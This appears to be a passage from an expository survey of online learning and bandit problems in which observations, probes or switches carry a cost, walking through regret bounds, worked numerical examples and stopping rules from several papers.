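If nothing links one round to the next, the learner can't keep up with the best fixed rule, even if she sees every prize after each round. Gatmiry and colleagues prove this with two boxes. The first is free and holds a tiny prize that hardly affects her payoff. The second costs 0.5 to open and holds 1 or nothing with equal probability.

The adversary tosses all the coins in advance and encodes the results in the tiny prizes. Suppose these prizes lie between 0 and 0.001, and the first is 0.0005. If the second box is full in that round, the next tiny prize is 0.00075, the middle of the upper half. If the box is empty, the next is 0.00025, the middle of the lower half. The adversary keeps halving the remaining interval this way. At the end, a single threshold lies above the tiny prize in every round when the second box was full and below it in every other round.

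A searcher who knew this threshold would open the second box exactly when it was full. She would net 0.5 in half of the rounds, or 2,500 in 10,000 rounds. The learner knows only the earlier tosses, which don't help her predict the current one. If she opens the second box, she pays 0.5 for an average prize of 0.5, so she can't expect to earn more than about zero. Her regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$.

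Gergatsouli and Tzamos had already obtained guarantees for adversarial prices in 2022, but only approximate ones, relative to a weaker benchmark. They limit the total cost of a shopper who wants low prices to a fixed multiple of the benchmark's, plus a remainder that grows more slowly than $T$. The multiple is needed because finding a good policy is hard even once all the prices are known. If the prices in each round can be anything, choosing one policy for all $T$ rounds is the same as searching once through boxes with related prices, where each round's combination of prices has probability $1/T$. The limit of four times the cost of the best fixed order therefore applies here too.

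## Paying for every observation or every switch

Pandora has to pay to see a prize before she can take it. In many other problems, the reward arrives whether or not anyone observes it. A chatbot's answer helps or misleads the person who asked, but the operator learns which only by paying someone to assess it. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph et al., 2023) studies this case. In each of $T$ periods, a player can use any of $K$ options for free but must pay $c$ to observe the reward. Her regret is the reward she forgoes by not always using the best option, plus what she pays for observations.

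### Why regret grows faster

A rough calculation shows the effect. After $n$ looks, her estimate of an option's average reward is off by something like $1/\sqrt n$, so she may settle on an option that is worse than the best by about that much. Over $T$ periods that loses her about $T/\sqrt n$, and the looks cost $cn$. The total,

$$cn+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

is smallest at $n=(T/2c)^{2/3}$, where it comes to about $1.9\,c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The table takes $c=1$ and ignores all other constants.

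| Periods | Looks | Total loss | $\sqrt T$, the order of regret when looks are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 877 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 18,900 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 136,000 | 407,000 | 10,000 |

A one-off fee of 1 on each of ten options would add at most 10 to every row.

Krueger and colleagues trace the difference to options that are nearly equal. It takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell apart two options whose averages differ by $\Delta$. If observations are free, each one loses the learner at most $\Delta$, so the comparison loses about $1/\Delta$ in total. If each observation costs $c$, the comparison costs about $c/\Delta^2$, because the fee does not shrink with the gap. The learner can avoid this cost by guessing, which may lose $T\Delta$ over $T$ periods. The worst gap is the one at which the two losses are equal, $\Delta=(c/T)^{1/3}$. With $c=1$ and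 a million periods, that gap is 0.01, and the learner loses about 10,000 either way.

The charge stops mattering only when it is tiny. If $c$ is below $1/(2\sqrt T)$, which is 0.0005 for a million periods, the formula gives more looks than there are periods. She then looks in every period and pays at most 500 over the million periods.

### The bounds

Tucker and colleagues prove that worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ under any policy. Their proof uses a set of coins, all fair except one that lands heads slightly more often. If the bias is of order $(c/T)^{1/3}$, a player who makes too few observations behaves almost as she would if all the coins were fair and rarely settles on the biased one, while making enough observations to find it costs as much as she would have lost otherwise. The constant in their bound is positive only for more than six options, but a later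 proof covers two or more.

They also turn ordinary bandit policies into policies for this problem. Suppose a policy's regret after $n$ periods with free observations is at most $B\sqrt n$. The player follows it and pays for every observation in the first $(TB/2c)^{2/3}$ periods, then stops paying. This works as long as she loses no more per period afterwards than she did before. She can ensure this by drawing one of her earlier choices at random and repeating it, since her expected loss per period then equals her average loss in the first phase. For good standard policies $B$ is about $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, which gives regret of order $(cK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

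*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that a player should do all her looking first, as Krueger and colleagues had argued informally. The player can simulate any policy in private, carrying out only the periods in which it calls for a look, in their original order. She can skip the other periods because they would have taught her nothing. When the simulation ends, she draws one option at random from those the policy would have used without looking, and uses it for all the remaining periods. Whatever the options are like, she pays the same charges and loses the same reward on average as she would under the original policy. The proof assumes that the options' odds stay the same over time, because otherwise an early look wouldn't be as good as a late one.

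Schur and colleagues also let the charge differ between options. When the options are independent, the sum of the charges determines worst-case regret, which is of order

$$\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^{1/3}T^{2/3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Ten options at 1 each are therefore about as hard as nine at 0.1 and one at 9.1. For the lower bound, when no single charge dominates the total, they consider problems in which one option is slightly better than the rest, and give each problem a weight proportional to that option's charge. A player who saves money by neglecting the expensive options then misses the good one too often.

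If similar options give similar rewards, she can learn about an expensive one by looking at its cheap neighbours. Schur and colleagues measure this with

$$\Gamma_T(c)=\int_0^{c_{\max}}\gamma_T\big(\{\text{options that cost at least }v\}\big)\,dv,$$

where $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ looks could give about a set of options. For independent options, $\Gamma_T(c)$ is at most the sum of the charges times $\tfrac12\ln(1+T/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the rewards. For related options it can be far smaller. In one of their examples, the expensive options have rewards that hardly vary, so there is almost nothing to learn about them. $\Gamma_T(c)$ then stays below 0.85 when $\sigma^2=1$, however much those options cost.

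Their policy has regret of order $(\Gamma_T(c))^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, including when the options are related. Nobody has shown that this is the best possible order when options with low charges reveal something about options with high charges. In simulations with 50 related options and 2,000 periods, the policy's regret hardly changed as the highest charge rose, while the regret of Tucker and colleagues' policies increased. The comparison is somewhat uneven because those policies assume a single charge for all options, so they had to use the highest one.

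### When to stop looking

A player can make all her observations first, so she has to decide only which option to observe next and when to stop. If she stops as soon as the next observation by itself is not worth its price, she stops too early.

Suppose a decision-maker has a known option that pays 0.7 per period and a new one that pays 1 when it succeeds, with a success rate equally likely to be 80 or 20 per cent. If her first observation is a success, she expects the new option to pay 0.68 per period, still less than 0.7, so a single observation can't change her choice and is worthless on its own. But two successes in a row, which happen 34 per cent of the time, raise her estimate to 0.76, and she switches. Being able to switch is worth 0.022 per period, or about 220 over 10,000 periods, so she should be willing to pay for two observations even at 50 each.

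The *mind-changing cost* rule of Krueger and colleagues corrects for this. The player estimates how many looks in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. She pays for another look if that many looks would cost less than a fraction $\alpha$ of what she expects to lose by committing now. In the example, two looks at 2 each cost 4, and committing to the known option loses 500 on average, because half the time she gives up 0.1 per period. With $\alpha=0.1$ she looks, because 4 is less than 50. In simulations over 10,000 periods with charges of 2 and 50, the rule never quite had the lowest regret, but it was more robust than its rivals to changes in the charge.

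Tucker and colleagues' rule comes with a guarantee. The player keeps a range of plausible averages for each option and holds on to the one with the highest lower limit. She stops when no other option could plausibly beat it by more than

$$w=\left(\frac{8c\ln(2KT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $\delta$ is the risk she accepts that one of her ranges is wrong. With two options, a charge of 1, a million periods and $\delta=0.5$, the threshold is 0.05, about five times the worst gap in the rough calculation.

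In Tucker and colleagues' simulations with two options, the mind-changing rule had lower regret than the other rule when the charge per look was high, and higher regret when it was 1 or less. The mind-changing rule makes the player commit earlier, and more often to the wrong option, so it is worth using only when the charge is high, the gap is small or the horizon is short.

It can help to spread the looks out if the player sees some features of the situation before each choice, such as who is visiting a news site. She may want to look only at unfamiliar cases. Under another of Tucker and colleagues' rules, she pays for a look whenever it would lower an upper limit on her future losses by more than $c$. They tested this rule on Yahoo's front page, where the player chooses among 20 articles for each visitor. It did as well as a prediction model fitted to all the data for free.

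### Even the best option needs watching

The rate $T^{2/3}$ is for the worst case. On any particular problem with a clear winner, regret eventually grows only like $\ln T$. In an ordinary bandit problem, only the inferior options contribute to this growth, because pulling the best one adds no regret. When the player pays for each observation, observing the best option contributes too. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021), in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that she has to observe the best option about as often as its closest rival, because she needs good estimates of both to be sure which is better.

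Schur and colleagues give the total for independent options with normally distributed noise. For large $T$, regret is at least about

$$2\sigma^2\ln T\left[\frac{c^*}{\Delta_{\min}^2}+\sum_{i}\frac{\Delta_i+c_i}{\Delta_i^2}\right].$$

The sum covers the inferior options. $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best one, $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, and $c^*$ is the charge for looking at the best option. One of their policies matches this bound up to constants and logarithmic factors.

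For example, take two options whose averages differ by 0.1, with a noise variance of 0.25, a charge of 1 per observation and a million periods. She needs about 691 observations of each option, and the formula gives a loss of 1,451, compared with 69 if observations were free. The formula holds only when the horizon is long enough for the gap. With a gap of 0.01, it would give a loss of nearly 139,000, although she could lose at most 10,000 by choosing an option blindly.

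The problem is even harder when two options tie for best. Merlis and colleagues show that the number of looks at the best options must then grow faster than any multiple of $\ln T$. No amount of evidence can prove that two options are exactly equal, so a player whose policy has to work on every problem must keep checking for smaller and smaller gaps, even though both options give the same expected reward.

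Under their own policy, the player compares the option with the highest lower limit to its strongest rival, and observes whichever of the two she knows less about. They tested it for 100,000 periods on two options, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. It used about 1/150 as many observations as the alternative policies but gave up four times as much reward. It still came out ahead when each observation cost more than 0.0025. When they added a second option that pays 1, it used as many observations as the other policies.

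### Seeing a reward before taking it

In the problems so far, the player sees an option's reward only after choosing it. In other problems, she can pay to see an option's reward for the current round before deciding whether to take it. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Costly Probes*, call this a *probe*. In each round of their problem, she can pay $c$ to probe one option and then take either its reward or the unseen reward of a fallback option. Rewards are drawn anew each round.

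Suppose option A always pays 0.6, and option B pays 1 half the time and otherwise nothing. Without probes, she should always use A. If she probes B and falls back on A when B is empty, she gets $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.6=0.8$ on average, so she should probe in every round if a probe costs less than 0.2. Probing A would be useless because its reward never varies. In general, probing option $i$ with fallback $j$ is worth

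$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_i,\mu_j)\big]-c,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward that the probe reveals and $\mu_j$ is the fallback's average.

A player who knew all the odds would keep paying for probes like this forever, so Elumar and colleagues compare the learner with someone who knows the odds and also pays for probes. Against a benchmark that always used A, a learner who paid 0.1 per probe could have a regret of −0.1 per round.

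Under their benchmark, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. It doesn't grow like $T^{2/3}$, because using an option still shows the learner its reward for free. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, her regret grows like $K\ln T$ on any given problem, and they prove this rate is the best possible.

The difficulty is the number of plans, each of which consists of an option to probe, a fallback, and the lowest revealed reward worth keeping. With ten options and five possible cut-offs, there are 460 plans, counting the ten that involve no probe. Elumar and colleagues' policy doesn't treat them as 460 separate arms, because the best plan always has one of three forms: use the best option without probing, probe another option with the best one as the fallback, or probe the best one with the second-best as the fallback. The cut-off is the fallback's estimated average reward.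 An error in that estimate rarely matters. If the estimate is 0.55 and the true average is 0.6, the choice is wrong only when the probe reveals a reward between those two values.

### A fixed budget and one final choice

A company that tests products before launching one wants to find the best product within a limited testing budget, regardless of how much the test versions earn. Guha and Munagala (2008), in *Sequential Design of Experiments via Linear Programming*, study this problem for a decision-maker who has a prior for each of several independent options. Each trial costs money and updates her belief about one option. When she stops, she chooses one option, and her payoff is its expected yield given what she has learned.

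If the alternative to the option that succeeds 80 or 20 per cent of the time has a known payoff of 0.7, a budget for one trial is worth nothing, while a budget for two adds 0.022 to the expected payoff. The Gittins index isn't optimal here, because rewards before the final choice don't count and those after it count in full. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even if one trial reveals everything about an option and all trials cost the same.

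Guha and Munagala avoid this by relaxing the problem into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Its size depends on the total number of possible records across the options, instead of on all their combinations. Ten options with 50 possible records each have 500 records in total, but about $10^{17}$ combinations. The solution gives an upper limit on what any policy could achieve, and they convert this solution into a policy that stays within the budget.

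Under this policy she tests the options in a fixed order and never returns to one she has left. It earns at least a quarter of what the best policy could earn with the same budget, even if that policy moves freely between options. If she can spend twice the budget, the guarantee rises to a third. The result also covers set-up costs for moving to a new option, since she pays each one only once.

If the decision maker has no budget limit and subtracts the cost of the trials from her payoff, a similar policy guarantees half the optimum. When one trial reveals an option's exact value, this becomes a version of Pandora's problem in which she may take a box without opening it, and simple plans guarantee 80 per cent of the optimum.

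### Charges for switching

When each switch carries a charge, no index policy is always optimal, even for a player who trusts her prior probabilities. The charge's effect on regret depends on how the rewards are generated.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, considers an adversary who fixes all the rewards in advance, each between 0 and 1, and a player who pays 1 per switch. Regret is measured against the single option with the highest total reward. A simple policy divides the horizon into blocks and keeps one option throughout each block. Blocks of length $L$ limit the switches to $T/L$, but they also leave the player only $T/L$ separate decisions, each worth up to $L$, which raises her regret from order $\sqrt{KT}$ to order $\sqrt{KTL}$. Balancing this regret against the switching costs gives blocks of about $(T/K)^{1/3}$ periods and a total loss of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.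 With two options and a million periods, each block lasts about 79 periods, and she makes up to 12,600 switches.

The adversary can force a loss nearly this large by letting all the rewards drift up and down together. If she uses one option this week and another next week, and the second does better, she can't tell whether it is the better option or all the rewards have risen. Only observations just before and just after a switch give a reliable comparison, so she has to pay for each comparison much as she would pay for an observation. In 2014 Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres used this idea to prove a lower bound of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\ln T$.

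Gan closed the gap in 2026. The lowest possible worst-case loss, switching charges included, is of order

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\big(\ln(2+T/K)\big)^{2/3}}$$

as long as this is less than $T$. Keeping to one option per block is therefore not optimal, contrary to a claim in 2021 by researchers who had left the logarithm out of the older lower bound.

Under Gan's policy, the player usually compares two options within a block by switching between them at a random time. She compares average rewards over the last 1, 2, 4 and more periods before the switch with averages over the same number of periods after it. The observations nearest the switch count most because they enter every comparison. She also sometimes leaves her current option for a few periods, more often after a poor reward. These short departures offset the loss from staying with a bad option for a whole block. She makes at most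 four switches per block. For two options and a million periods, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, but the theorem does not specify the constants, so her actual saving could be smaller.

If the rewards are random and their odds never change, the charge has much less effect. Old observations are as informative as new ones, so the player can group her pulls. Suppose she alternates between two options in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 pulls and so on, until the evidence against one of them is strong enough to drop it. She may pull the worse option a few times as often as necessary, but she makes fewer than 40 switches in a million periods. At 1 per switch, the total charge is small compared with a worst-case regret of order 1,000. Gan cites 1988 work by Agrawal, Hegde and Teneketzis, who found policies for this case that are efficient in the long run despite the charge.

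Over short horizons the charge still matters, as it did for the firms that paid to replace temporary workers.
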